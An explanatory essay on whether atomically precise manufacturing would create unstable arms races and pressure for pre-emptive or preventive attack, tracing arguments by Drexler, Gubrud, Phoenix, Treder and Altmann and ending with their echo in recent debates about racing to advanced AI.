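# Arms races over a decisive manufacturing technology and the pressure to strike first

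## What the technology is and what makes an arms race unstable

Atomically precise manufacturing, called molecular manufacturing in older texts, is a proposed way of building objects large enough to use by putting molecules into designed positions, one small reaction at a time. Nobody has built such a system, and scientists disagree about whether anybody can. Since 1986, a small group of writers has argued that the first state to have one could multiply its arsenal within weeks or even days. They argue that the prospect alone might push rivals into a reckless race, or into attacking while they were still strong enough. The writers took most of their terms from nuclear strategy, and people have since made much the same argument about advanced AI.

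### Assemblers and nanofactories

The ribosome, a molecular machine inside living cells, reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids into a protein in the order the strand specifies. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, count it as a proof of principle for artificial molecular manufacturing, but allow that the artificial technology "may not be feasible". The engineer K. Eric Drexler gave that technology its first popular account in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. His basic device was the assembler, which the glossary to the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), describes as a programmable molecular machine that could build virtually any molecular structure from simpler chemical parts, rather like a computer-driven machine shop. With the right program, an assembler could build another assembler. Drexler lists what it would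 need in a passage reprinted in Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle's survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), namely materials, energy, instructions, and machinery to read the instructions and process the materials.

Drexler later decided that tiny free-standing replicators were needlessly complicated. His more technical 1992 book, *Nanosystems*, describes what people now call a nanofactory: a fixed machine, desktop-sized or larger, containing a vast number of small tools. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, explains how it would work. The factory would take in simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Devices inside it would grip these molecules, and tiny gears and motors would carry them to the workpiece and bring them together in a controlled order, whereas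 in ordinary solution chemistry molecules drift about and meet by chance. Larger machines would then join the small pieces into bigger ones until the product was finished. A data file would set the design, as it does for a 3D printer.

Parts this small move very short distances, so they could cycle very quickly. Drexler estimates that each device could perform more than a million operations per second and that a one-kilogram object could be made in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). All of this is calculated from a design on paper.

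A government could use a nanofactory to build more nanofactories and then weapons, even if the machine were bolted to the floor and could not spread on its own. This danger is separate from "grey goo", the popular fear that runaway replicators will eat the biosphere.

### Why it would matter for security

Drexler's 1986 military argument, which takes up one short passage, rests on three properties of the system: it can make more of itself, it can make almost anything, and its owners can have designs ready before it exists.

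The effect of self-copying depends on the doubling time, the time a production system needs to make machinery equal to its own capacity. Ten doublings increase a state's capacity roughly a thousandfold, and twenty roughly a millionfold. An economy that grows by 5 per cent a year takes about fourteen years to double. Drexler's calculations put the doubling time of a mature system below 10,000 seconds, and at that pace ten doublings would take a little over a day.

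The technology could have large consequences even if it fell far short of that. A workable threshold is a system that makes a wide range of complex, high-performance products for $1,000 per kilogram or less, with each kilogram of machinery producing a kilogram of products in three days or less. If those products can include the machinery itself, the machinery can double in three days or less. A three-day doubling time is about 26 times longer than Drexler's figure, but ten doublings would still take only a month. The price limit is also lenient, since Drexler expects the main cost to be raw materials at around a dollar a kilogram. A modern fighter aircraft, by comparison, costs several thousand dollars per kilogram. How soon shortages of energy and feedstock would halt the doubling is disputed.

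A state would need no separate arms industry because the same technology could make such a wide range of products. Drexler wrote that assemblers could not build everything that could exist, so 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* goes a little too far in comparing the technology to a perfect 3D printer that can produce anything. Assemblers would also rearrange atoms without changing their nuclei, so they could not turn carbon into plutonium, though they might well build the equipment for a weapons programme. Within those limits, a state could copy its existing weapons in better materials, or make new ones, on machines that had been making solar panels a week earlier. Today, special plants, unusual materials and large workforces tend to reveal arms production. Open Philanthropy is concerned that atomically precise manufacturing would let people make weapons quickly and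 cheaply with an extremely small industrial base.

Design-ahead means designing products in detail, from known science, before the tools that can build them exist. New weapons have usually spread more slowly than design-ahead might allow. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, gives the example of the aircraft carrier. The British navy introduced it in 1917 but long treated it as a scout for the battleships, while Japan and the United States saw what carriers could do and deployed them accordingly. Carriers upset the naval order only after a country had built enough of them and worked out how to use them. With designs on file and a short doubling time, the wait for production might almost vanish, but developing good doctrine might still take time, and untested weapons often perform worse than expected.

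Design-ahead is also hard to see from outside, because a library of weapon designs is only a set of files until the factory starts production. Chyba points out that states tend to assume the worst about progress they cannot observe. A missile-defence system needs flight tests that rivals can watch, whereas a government's advances in AI or cyber weapons may stay hidden until it uses them, or even afterwards.

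Drexler concluded from these properties that the state that made the breakthrough could build "a decisive military force" with unprecedented speed. A lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all the others, including nuclear powers, is now called a decisive strategic advantage.

### Who raised the question

The warning reached military circles within a decade. In 1995 Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke at a conference on the technology organised by Foresight, a group that promotes it. He said that its military uses had more potential than nuclear weapons to change the world balance of power. According to Stanford University's *Nano-tech*, he also worried that ill-informed restrictions would give a permanent advantage to whoever ignored them. For the 1997 meeting in the same series, Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote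 a much longer analysis, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which applied Cold War stability theory and concluded that no armed peace between hostile states with the technology would last. In April 2003 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small research group, published a list of eleven risks that included an unstable arms race between two competing nations (KurzweilAI, *Dealing with future nanotech dangers*, 2003). The physicist Jürgen Altmann then brought the subject into the field of arms control. In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005), he assessed the military uses of nanotechnology in general and asked which of them states should limit in advance. In the abstract of a lecture, he singled out self-replicating systems as the much more dangerous kind, because of "a race in autonomous military production and pressures for pre-emptive attack".

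From the start, Gubrud applied his argument to any military production system that advanced AI had fully automated, not only to molecular manufacturing. He reasoned that people, more than materials or technology, had set the pace of weapons-building in the Cold War, because they get tired, go home, make mistakes and sometimes object. A production system that needs no people can in principle build more of itself, whatever its parts are made of. So Gubrud expected "essentially the same dilemmas" from AI even if assemblers turned out to be unworkable. The present debate about racing to advanced AI therefore bears on atomically precise manufacturing, at least on the incentives of states. It is a poorer guide to doubling times, since ordinary automated factories would, in Gubrud's view, copy themselves much more slowly than molecular ones.

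### What makes a rivalry stable

Arms-race stability, one of two kinds of stability that strategists distinguish, means that neither side gains much by suddenly building faster. Gubrud's test is whether small differences in the race would shift the balance of power. If a rival will match any extra effort and a slight lag does no harm, neither side has much reason to speed up. The late Cold War met this test in one respect, since by his account both superpowers could have made nuclear weapons several times faster but had no reason to.

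Crisis stability means that neither side gains much by attacking first during a confrontation. Land-based missiles with several warheads each are the standard nuclear example of instability, because an attacker could hope to destroy many warheads in a vulnerable silo by using only one or two of its own. Chyba notes that multiple-warhead missiles are less dangerous on submarines, because an enemy cannot find the submarines and so has little temptation to strike.

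The submarines matter because they give their owner a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. A country can keep this capability even after deep cuts to its arsenal. The United States and Russia have reduced their arsenals by about 85 per cent since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear Risk* (2018), and both made sure they could still strike back with devastating effect.

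Nuclear powers could continue a costly arms race for decades while the temptation to strike first stayed low. With fast manufacturing, the race itself might increase that temptation. If a few days of extra production could decide a war, starting the machines during a crisis would be a hostile move, much as mobilising an army was in 1914.

States that want no war may still drift towards one because of a security dilemma, in which what one state does to feel safe makes others less safe. For example, American missile defence may help to deter North Korea, but Chyba explains that China can see it as a shield against the few missiles that would survive an American first strike. A factory that can make anything would make the problem worse, because a rival that knew it existed still could not tell whether its owner wanted to build cheap housing or a new air force.

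A commitment problem arises because a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its greater power later. In 1946 the Soviet Union could have sworn never to exploit an atomic bomb, but the United States would have had no way to enforce that promise once the Soviets had one. When power shifts through ordinary economic growth, the declining state has years to adjust or to test its rival's intentions, but it would have almost no time to do either if the rival's lead grew in days or weeks.

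### Pre-emptive and preventive attack

A pre-emptive attack is a strike by a state that believes its enemy is about to strike. Gubrud's example is American nuclear posture in the 1950s, when the United States was ready to launch a massive first strike if a major war seemed inevitable. A preventive attack comes earlier, when a state expects its rival to be much stronger later. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq had no nuclear weapon to strike with.

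The early literature on atomically precise manufacturing tends to use "pre-emptive" for both pre-emption and prevention. Gubrud applies the word to hostile fleets at close quarters, where whoever fires first gains an advantage, which is pre-emption in the strict sense. He also applies it to a superpower that attacks a fast-rising competitor, which is prevention, and to a weaker state that begins its build-up early and in secret, which is not an attack. Altmann's phrase "pressures for pre-emptive attack" could cover either kind of strike.

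Forces that can survive a first strike remove most of the reason for pre-emption. They do less against a preventive motive if the declining state fears that they will no longer be enough to protect it a year from now. That state would need some assurance about the future, which the commitment problem makes hard to give.

### Four views of the danger

Gubrud argues that no armed peace would last between rivals with this technology, so states must eventually merge their security into one international system. Drexler's 1986 warning that "we cannot afford to have an oppressive state take the lead" suggests a different policy, in which a trustworthy state develops the technology first. A more recent view, from the AI debate, is that states can deter a breakthrough by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to one. Altmann and other supporters of arms control hold that rivals can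 reach a stable agreement, provided they negotiate early and can verify compliance.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. If a lead would grow slowly, or if nuclear deterrence would survive it, then getting the technology first is worth less and falling behind is less frightening. If states seldom attack a rival who is about to overtake them, Gubrud's forecast looks too pessimistic and threats of sabotage look less believable. The case for having a trustworthy state win is weaker if racing makes even trustworthy states neglect safety. An agreement is of little use unless its members can detect cheating in time to respond and would keep to it even when one of them saw a chance to win outright.

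## The view that no armed peace would last

Gubrud's 1997 paper describes a contest between rough equals, because he thought no one country was likely to get far ahead. He expected a race to begin once the technology seemed about five years away, with the United States, Japan and Europe in the lead and Russia, China, India, Israel and others joining in. Each year cut from the development time would cost much more than the last, so a country that could not afford a Manhattan Project might still finish only a few years after one that could. The winner would have those few years to decide whether to impose a world order that kept competitors from rising, and he doubted that a democracy would attack a large country unprovoked. Several states would then have the technology, each with its own armed forces.

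He argued that peace between such states would break down, even if none wished the others harm, because of how fast their arsenals would grow and where the weapons would end up.

### The build-up

Suppose two states have identical production systems that start at the same size and double in a fixed time d. If one state starts later by a time t, it is behind by a factor of 2^(t/d) for as long as both keep doubling. Gubrud writes that each lost generation of replicators would mean roughly a two-to-one disadvantage in force levels. He suggests that the basic machines might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. At that speed, a two-hour delay would be eight generations and would leave the late starter at a disadvantage of 256 to 1. He also thinks that a lead of only a few to one might be enough to guarantee the success of a surprise attack. A delay of about 24 minutes would put a state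 three to one behind.

Fifteen minutes is about eleven times faster than Drexler's figure, and it is disputed whether any real system could come near either speed. The table shows how much depends on the speed. "Growth over" means the leader would have used up its materials and energy before the other side began.

| Doubling time | Two hours late | One day late | One week late |
|---|---|---|---|
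| 15 minutes | 256 to 1 | growth over | growth over |
| 10,000 seconds | 1.6 to 1 | 400 to 1 | growth over |
| 3 days | 1.02 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 1 year | no real gap | no real gap | 1.01 to 1 |

The lead would also be temporary. Gubrud expected the race to slow down once each side began to run short of matter and energy, perhaps within hours. If the two sides have equal supplies, the late starter then catches up. Suppose each begins with one kilogram of machinery and has enough materials and energy to reach a billion tonnes, which takes forty doublings, or ten hours. State A starts at midnight and State B at two in the morning. At ten o'clock, A has its billion tonnes and B has about four million. A can grow no further, but B keeps doubling and catches up by noon, permanently ending the overwhelming superiority A had held for most of the morning.

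Because that window is short, each side would want to start first. A state that waits for proof that its rival has begun is already several doublings behind, so it may start on a suspicion. It also has good reason to hide its work, because the delay t is the time its rival takes to notice, decide and start, and at Gubrud's speed each hour of concealment adds another factor of sixteen to its lead. He thought the temptation would be greatest for a state with slightly worse machines or fewer resources, since it would lose a fair race. Such a state might build early and in secret, and then, once its enemies found out, feel that it had to use its advantage before losing it.

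Starting at the same moment would not guarantee equality either, because the two sides' machines would never match exactly. If one side's replicators took fifteen minutes to copy themselves and the other's took sixteen, the faster side would have nearly six times as many after ten hours.

At some point a state also has to stop copying machines and use them to make weapons. Gubrud estimated that this would take minutes to hours. The basic machines would build more specialised ones, which would then build the weapons or assemble themselves into weapons, and the whole process might take as little as a day. He expected early systems to be slower and to need special facilities such as vats of fluid. Even so, a state would learn little about what a rival could field next week by counting its existing weapons. Altmann wrote, in a passage reproduced in Airminded's *The nanobot will always get through*,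 that nearly unlimited cheap production "would contradict the very idea of quantitative arms control".

It is less clear why the first state would begin at all. Gubrud argued that a state able to multiply its forces at little cost would be holding itself back artificially if it did not, and he did not expect a very large gap between what states could build and what they did build to last. Umbrello and Baum reply that arms races are not inevitable. They note that only ten of about 200 countries have ever built nuclear weapons, that only two of those ran an open-ended race, and that chemical and biological weapons have produced nothing comparable. Gubrud's own estimate that China or India could build tens of thousands of warheads in about a decade with ordinary technology also supports their view, since neither has built nearly that many.

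Gubrud could fairly answer that restraint carried little risk in those cases, since a country with a few hundred survivable warheads loses little by having fewer than its rival. States have often left arms factories idle when a late start did them no harm, which is weak evidence of what they would do if half an hour mattered. But their restraint does suggest that a build-up would need a trigger, such as a crisis or a false report. Gubrud himself thought that states might begin slowly and cautiously, each responding to the others.

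### Forces at close quarters

When growth slowed, each side would keep improving and rearranging its forces and look for more raw material. Much of that material lies in the oceans and in space, where ownership is unsettled. Gubrud imagined seas filled at every depth with small armed machines from both sides, all mixed together, and similar fleets in near-Earth orbit.

Fleets mixed in this way would be very vulnerable to surprise. The attacker would send out an encrypted order shortly before a chosen moment, when all its machines would fire at their nearest enemies. Even if the victim had programmed its own machines to hit back as soon as any of them detected an ambush, most of its fleet would be under fire before the warning arrived. The warning could not travel faster than light, and the machines would delay it further because they take time to process it and pass it on.

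The gain from surprise depends on how quickly a weapon reaches its target compared with how quickly a warning spreads. As the build-up continues, more machines occupy the same space and the distance between neighbours shrinks. In three dimensions, this distance is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of machines, so a thousand times as many would be about a tenth as far apart, and a shot at a given speed would arrive in about a tenth of the time. The warning would still have to cross the whole fleet. Gubrud therefore concluded that the advantage of striking first would grow as the two sides armed. He thought orbit was the worst place, because some weapons there might strike at or near the speed of light.

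For a surprise attack to give an advantage, an attacking machine must also usually survive destroying its target, or destroy more than one. If each attacker were used up in destroying one enemy machine, two equal fleets would destroy each other and neither side would gain much. Land-based missiles with several warheads meet this condition.

Borders on land would be somewhat safer. Missiles made of better materials could fly under power the whole way and arrive much sooner than today's ballistic missiles, so a country that didn't attack first might suffer enormous damage in the first minutes of a war. But flight times would not keep falling towards zero as arsenals grew, because the two sides' home territories would stay apart. Gubrud also considered bombs that tunnel through rock, and expected states to build underground defences against them. Distant settlements in space might eventually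 be beyond the reach of any first strike, though he warned that a rush to claim territory there could start the war it was meant to escape.

Gubrud thought it more likely that "a war would find a way to start itself" in such a tense confrontation than that commanders could keep the fighting in the disputed zones, with each side too afraid for its own population to attack the other's. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, the founders of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, later raised the same worry in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), pointing out that mixed forces that could act on their own and react very fast could escalate by accident.

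### Nuclear weapons in the same world

Gubrud considered the objection that nuclear weapons would keep the peace whatever happened at sea. He wrote that a large nuclear arsenal ought to be enough to deter any adventure likely to provoke its use, but gave several reasons why this protection might weaken.

He argued that once a build-up had filled the oceans with tiny sensors, nobody could hide anything as large as a Trident missile submarine there. Weapons on land would face sabotage, because a state could slip devices the size of small insects into a rival's territory. These might quietly disable warheads at critical points or swarm over them at a set time. States have traditionally tolerated peacetime spying, so such an infiltration would fall somewhere between peace and war, and a victim that discovered it might get no further warning before an attack.

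Meanwhile, the attacker could protect its own people. Machines built by assemblers could dig deep, widely scattered tunnels with sealed life support, and transport could empty the cities within a few hours. He thought a state could build all this within days, in the middle of a crisis. Missile defence has always had the problem that a single warhead getting through does unacceptable damage, but cheap interceptors built in almost any number would at least thin out a limited attack, and the shelters would reduce the harm from the rest. With all these measures, he believed, an advanced power could safely disarm even the United States of 1997.

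Gubrud himself had strong reservations about these scenarios, because they assume that one side has raced ahead while the other has stood still, which he did not think plausible. A country falling behind could hide its warheads better, design missiles to get past the new defences, and build many more of them. The world had made about 125,000 nuclear explosives since 1945, and he reckoned that the United States could produce hundreds of thousands if it had to. States with the new technology could make millions. Some might build weapons meant to spread as much radioactivity as possible, since radiation would probably damage very small machines easily. The result could be a second balance of terror, much larger than the first and "yet still perhaps unstable".

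Timing is a problem for both sides of this argument. A big nuclear expansion takes about a decade by ordinary methods, so a laggard would have to begin long before a race that lasts a day. Submarines, however, become detectable only after a build-up has reached saturation, while the pressure to start first is greatest at the beginning. In the example above, State B would be behind by 256 to 1 by morning, but its submarines would still be at sea. Whether deterrence would hold in such a case is disputed, but nothing in the first hours of the race removes the deterrent.

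The bolder version of the argument still spread. *Small Security* (2002), a paper by Petersen and Egan for the US National Defense University, quoted at length Gubrud's conclusion that deterrence would become obsolete but left out his point about the laggard's warheads.

### Why the nuclear stand-off may be a poor guide

Phoenix and Treder argued for several years that a nanotechnology arms race would lack the factors that had restrained the nuclear powers. Treder (2005) named two of them in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, the fear of mutual destruction and trade.

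Part of the difficulty is the number of states involved. The Cold War had two main rivals, and their stand-off was fairly stable once they were roughly equal. Phoenix and Treder expected many countries to join a race in atomically precise manufacturing unless somebody rigorously restricted it. Ten states would form forty-five pairs of rivals, and a state that arms to match one rival will alarm the others.

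These programmes would also be harder to track. Building a nuclear weapon takes a slow, expensive industrial effort that outsiders can usually follow. In their comparison, a "starter" nanofactory would be easier to smuggle than a stick of gum, and its owner could use it to build larger ones. Treder added that a country would find it nearly impossible to know how much its neighbour could soon make. Both men accepted that this uncertainty might make governments more careful, but it might also tempt them to attack before the technology spread further.

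The weapons themselves would change faster. Designers could make a prototype directly from a file in a few hours, at no higher cost per copy than in mass production, and could take more risks because a failed design would waste little time or money. Phoenix wrote in the Federation of American Scientists' *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) that quick development gives rivals less chance to see a weapon being developed. However, the 2008 chapter predicts that software would take up most of the work on any weapon that responds to its surroundings, and faster manufacturing would not speed up that work. New kinds of weapon might therefore appear much more slowly than new copies of old ones.

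Trade is the other missing restraint. Countries that trade heavily seldom fight one another, but a country with nanofactories could meet nearly all its material needs from local resources. Phoenix and Treder did not expect trade in designs to replace trade in goods as a source of trust, because files are easy to copy and accusations of theft would follow. Conquest would also be less of a burden than it is now, because a victor might rebuild a ruined country cheaply and robot soldiers would spare the aggressor's own troops. Gubrud had earlier argued that trade would decline just as the seabed, Antarctica and space became worth claiming. Trade is probably the weakest of these restraints, since Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other until the summer of 1914. It would also fade over years, so its loss would affect how hostile states were when a crisis came but would have little effect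 during the hours of the race itself.

Gubrud expected several countries to develop the technology at about the same time, but the two men thought this unclear. They wrote that with rapid doubling and designs prepared in advance, even a few months' lead could be decisive. The arithmetic supports them if the doubling time is short. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix noted that a factory able to copy itself in a day could become a billion factories in a month. A country three months ahead would have finished multiplying its factories before its rival had a single working machine, and Gubrud's window of a few hours would last months.

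They inferred from this that if everybody agrees the first owner of the technology should immediately disarm the rest, a state that develops it and has not been attacked can conclude that it is the first. This temporary certainty encourages it to strike at once. The reasoning is valid only if every owner would attack without delay. A state that developed the technology later would see no sign of an earlier owner that had held back or was still building quietly. It would wrongly think itself first and might attack a stronger opponent.

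Phoenix also described a more ordinary kind of preventive attack, in which a country might devastate a rival's technical base, or force intrusive surveillance on it, before the rival had the technology. He thought attack would be much easier than defence, and that the mix of weapons would change too quickly for anyone to calculate whether deterrence still held. Treder (2006), in *Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel*, wrote that if only one side had the technology, the war might end very quickly and leave the victor in command of the world. If both had it, the war could be long, with casualties in the billions.

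In 2003 Phoenix suggested a single international programme as the safest way to develop the technology. By 2014 he preferred gradual, open work by academics and hobbyists, largely because it would make a sudden national lead less likely. He still feared a secret government project, which he thought might take as little as ten years and give no warning. But he was also more hopeful that the threat might never materialise. He gave the example of petrol, which could have sounded terrifying in advance, but whose use as an incendiary turned out not to be a major danger.

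### A race between allies

The most detailed story of how such a race might begin predates Gubrud's paper. It appears in *Unbounding the Future* (1991), a popular book by Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, in a chapter available online as the Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*. The chapter presents four scenarios, explicitly not as forecasts.

In the third scenario, Japan, Europe and the United States have been at peace, and formally or informally allied, for many years. They have lost their common enemy and quarrel about trade. An isolated and somewhat defensive Japan builds the first device for positioning molecules, in a government laboratory with no invited foreign researchers. It announces the results but keeps the methods secret. The secrecy hardly delays the others. A French laboratory soon succeeds by a different route, and Europe guards the details, citing competitiveness.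 The Americans follow a year later with Department of Defense funding.

Military planners then simulate wars on paper and on computers, and "come away shaken". They keep finding more ways for a technically superior power to disarm all its opponents safely. Defences seem possible in principle, but seem impossible to build in time. No government is especially hostile, but planners have to prepare for what other powers could do, whatever those powers intend, and commercial secrecy has already hidden most of what the planners would need to know. By the end, each power is developing military systems "with the quiet goal of preemptive use". Negotiators are trying to keep up, and the story ends before it is clear whether they succeed.

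Commercial secrecy is the main cause of the outcome in this story, and it takes effect before anybody can build a weapon. That makes the story more believable than one that starts with an aggressive dictator. It also makes the outcome less certain, as the fourth scenario shows. In that scenario, the same three powers keep their economies closely tied and publish their research openly. They still set up classified programmes, but these fall behind because secrecy slows the exchange of ideas among scientists. Joint research gives every country a fairly good view of what the others are doing, and the technology matures mainly for civilian use.

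If secrecy slows research that much, the most secretive state cannot easily be the first to build a working system. The state that starts in secret in Gubrud's scenario avoids this problem because it already has a working system and only needs to run it. The 1991 text described the years before that point, when the allies could still choose differently. Gubrud was much less optimistic about the years after it. He wrote that the mere existence of separate armed forces within reach of one another "contains the germ" of a confrontation, even where there is no political conflict.

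### How much depends on self-copying

The huge odds against a late starter come entirely from self-copying. If two states had factories that could produce weapons quickly but could not produce more factories, a state that started two hours late would have eight hours' output when its rival had ten. It would be behind by 1.25 to 1, and that ratio would shrink every hour. Starting in secret from a single smuggled machine and digging shelters for a whole population in a few days also require self-copying.

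Even when factories can copy themselves, a state's lead is limited by how much room it has left to grow. If each state already has civilian factories equal to an eighth of what its resources could support, only three doublings remain, and neither side can build up more than eight times as much machinery as the other. The first to switch its factories to weapons would still be ahead for a few production cycles, but the enormous ratios are possible only while the technology is new and there is little of it. This fits Gubrud's own view that the greatest danger would come as the technology emerged. His precedent was the thirteen years from the first Soviet atomic bomb to the Cuban missile crisis, when long-range missiles cut warning times to minutes and planners feared that their bombers would be destroyed before they could take off. The rivalry continued for decades after 1962, but he thought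 its most destabilising phase was over.

Mixed fleets would be dangerous even without self-copying. An ordinary industry that filled the same waters with armed drones over twenty years would create much the same temptation to fire first, provided each drone could destroy several others. Any cheap and flexible way of making things would also lead to fast design and the loss of trade. A reader can therefore reject fifteen-minute doubling, the most dramatic part of Gubrud's argument, as absurd and still have reason to worry about the rest.

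Secrecy matters most at intermediate speeds. If two states could watch each other's factories, the delay in the formula would shrink to the time needed to decide and respond. With a three-day doubling time, a government that took a day to react would fall behind by 1.26 to 1. It would be about a fifth weaker than its rival, which it could probably tolerate. With a fifteen-minute doubling time, a government that took an hour to react would be behind by sixteen to one. It could keep up only by letting its machines respond automatically, and then a false alarm could start the race.

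Gubrud's claims about secrecy are also hard to reconcile. He describes states conducting build-ups that their rivals do not notice, while the same states send insect-sized devices deep into one another's territory to find and disable nuclear weapons. Devices that can find a warhead can presumably find a large and growing factory. Both claims can be true if one side is far enough ahead to see into its rival's territory while keeping its own hidden. Gubrud considers a lead that large implausible, but he thinks states would fear it anyway, and he calls that fear the most compelling reason to expect an arms race.

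## The view that a trustworthy state should get there first

Drexler assumed in 1986 that some "leading force", probably one or more governments, would build the first assembler. He thought bans and protests might affect who built it but could not stop it from being built. The leader would briefly be overwhelmingly stronger than everyone else and would probably use its strength to stop others from catching up. He therefore wanted the democracies to build it first and to decide in advance how to use their lead.

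### Why it would matter who leads

Drexler thought that defeat by a state with assemblers could be worse than defeat by a state with nuclear weapons. Bombs can destroy a country but are of little use for governing one, and they had not put down guerrilla wars or civil unrest. A government with assemblers and AI could control people by filling a territory with tiny surveillance devices, having machines listen to every conversation, and drugging whole populations cheaply. Even brutal rulers have depended on their subjects' labour, but robots could replace it, and Drexler feared that a totalitarian state might then simply kill its subjects.

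For this reason he rejected unilateral restraint. He saw some sense in giving up nuclear weapons and relying on popular resistance, because nuclear weapons cannot hold territory. But he thought that neither nonviolent resisters nor armed guerrillas could hold out against assemblers. He also thought a protest movement could stop research only where the public has power, so even at its most successful it would give the lead to a more repressive country.

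Admiral Jeremiah applied the same reasoning to regulation in 1995, when he warned that restrictions would favour whoever ignored them. He also feared that they would hold back useful commercial work. In Stanford University's version, he blames "the uninformed policy maker". Petersen and Egan print "uniformed", which is probably a misprint. Their longer extract shows that he had in mind "five smart guys from Somalia", or from some other poor country, who saw a chance to turn the world upside down.

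If the main danger is a large hostile state, a democracy might protect against it by getting the technology first. If five people in a small laboratory could do the same damage, getting there first helps only if that democracy then watches every laboratory in the world. Jeremiah's warning applies only to rules that some people can ignore, so it is no objection to a restriction that somebody could enforce on everyone.

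### What the leader would do with its time

Dangerous replicators would be much easier to design than defences against them, so Drexler wanted the leader to keep the technology contained while it worked on defences, but to let other people benefit in the meantime. It could hand out limited assemblers, built to make only one product, for example, or to run only on specially prepared materials. This would share the wealth without giving anyone the means to make weapons or more assemblers. Researchers could work in sealed assembler laboratories, which would let information in and out but keep assemblers and their products inside.

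All this was meant to gain time to build what Drexler called active shields, automatic defences with built-in limits that would prevent their owner from using them to attack. He thought they were possible mainly because automated engineering would be so fast. If machines could design things a million times faster than people, they could do a million years of ordinary engineering in a year. His plan therefore needs advanced AI as well as assemblers, and the leader would have to keep its lead for roughly a year.

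He illustrated the idea with a missile defence in space. The system would fire only at a massive flight of missiles, so its owner could not use it to blockade space. It might be unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's, and no general would command it from day to day. Foreign inspectors could check the key designs, components and production steps to confirm these limits without learning how to build such a system.

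Even a neutral shield that stopped both sides' missiles might not reassure the weaker side, which would lose more because it relied on missiles to make up for weaker forces. A Soviet Union without assemblers would have faced an enemy with assembler-built armies and had no nuclear threat to hold them off. Shields against replicators would be even harder to arrange. Shields covering only the democracies would leave rivals free to build whatever they liked at home, while worldwide shields would have to operate inside rivals' borders.

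Drexler knew that rivals would be frightened. He thought the democracies could not keep a great breakthrough secret, because too many people would work on it for too many years. If Soviet analysts discovered a secret military programme, their leaders "might choose to attack while they still could". He did not trust a balance of power either, since a lag of a single day might be fatal, and joint development with the Soviet bloc could leave the two sides like gunmen facing each other with weapons drawn. His compromise was a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", with policies to make it as unthreatening as possible. He suggested creating open institutions whose aims would be very hard to change and inviting the Soviets to take part, which might reassure them a little even if they refused. He concluded that if the democracies were strong and threatened no government's control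 of its own territory, their opponents would presumably see no advantage in attacking.

This is the weakest step in the plan. It is hard to see how a leader could stop a determined nuclear power from catching up without threatening its control of its own territory. Drexler himself ruled out conquest as a way to suppress research, because it would mean occupying nuclear-armed countries. The leader would have to hope that its rivals accept permanent inferiority in return for a promise, which is the commitment problem again. Slow-changing institutions would make the promise somewhat more believable, but a government that could build a new army in a week could probably abolish them.

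### How much a crash programme would buy

Gubrud estimated that a crash effort would gain a few years at most, partly for political reasons. The United States built the atomic bomb quickly because it feared a German one. Without a similar threat, he expected sceptics to keep budgets small, so research would have to earn its funding by yielding useful products. The industry would then probably develop in several countries at once. He also doubted that the United States was even a few years ahead of its nearest rivals in industrial technology.

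A few years might still be enough, since Drexler's shields need only about one year of very fast engineering. Gubrud's doubts about what the leader would do with its advantage are a more serious objection. He expected nuclear weapons to remain a powerful deterrent until the new technology was highly refined, and even then he thought politicians might lack the nerve to attack a large arsenal. He also doubted that a democracy would attack a large country unprovoked, even one that had already lost its nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, the potential targets would be hurrying to catch up.

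If he is right, the leader will let its advantage expire, and several hostile powers will end up with the technology after a race that has made them trust one another less. A supporter of Drexler's plan could reply that the leader only has to finish its shields, without attacking anybody. But the shields would then have to hold against rival states that also have assemblers, which is much harder than stopping accidents and terrorists.

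Gubrud also thought that military planners habitually imagine their own side's new weapons working perfectly against an enemy who behaves as expected and cannot match them. In his view, anyone who expected the United States to stay dominant by staying ahead in technology was making much the same mistake.

### The same case for advanced AI

Drexler applied his argument to AI in the same chapter, because he expected AI capability to explode once AI systems could build better ones. The idea became influential in 2024, when two long essays about it appeared. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* in June, and Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October.

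*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief behind such essays the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect AI systems to take over AI research, so that the leader's progress speeds up and its lead keeps widening. The leader would then use AI to develop weapons and defences, such as huge swarms of drones, cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation, and far better missile defences, until it could neutralise its opponents with little loss to itself. The doctrine assumes that the people who run the AI will be able to control it.

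Aschenbrenner thought a lead of mere months could be decisive if the acceleration was fast enough. He pictured robot factories turning out thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile; Gubrud had pictured replicating assemblers doing much the same. Once it was clear that the United States would win, Aschenbrenner wanted it to offer China and other adversaries a guarantee of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits if they accepted limits on the spread of the technology. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and hoped for an "eternal 1991" in which they kept the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War.

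The idea also reached the US government. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also cites the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win.

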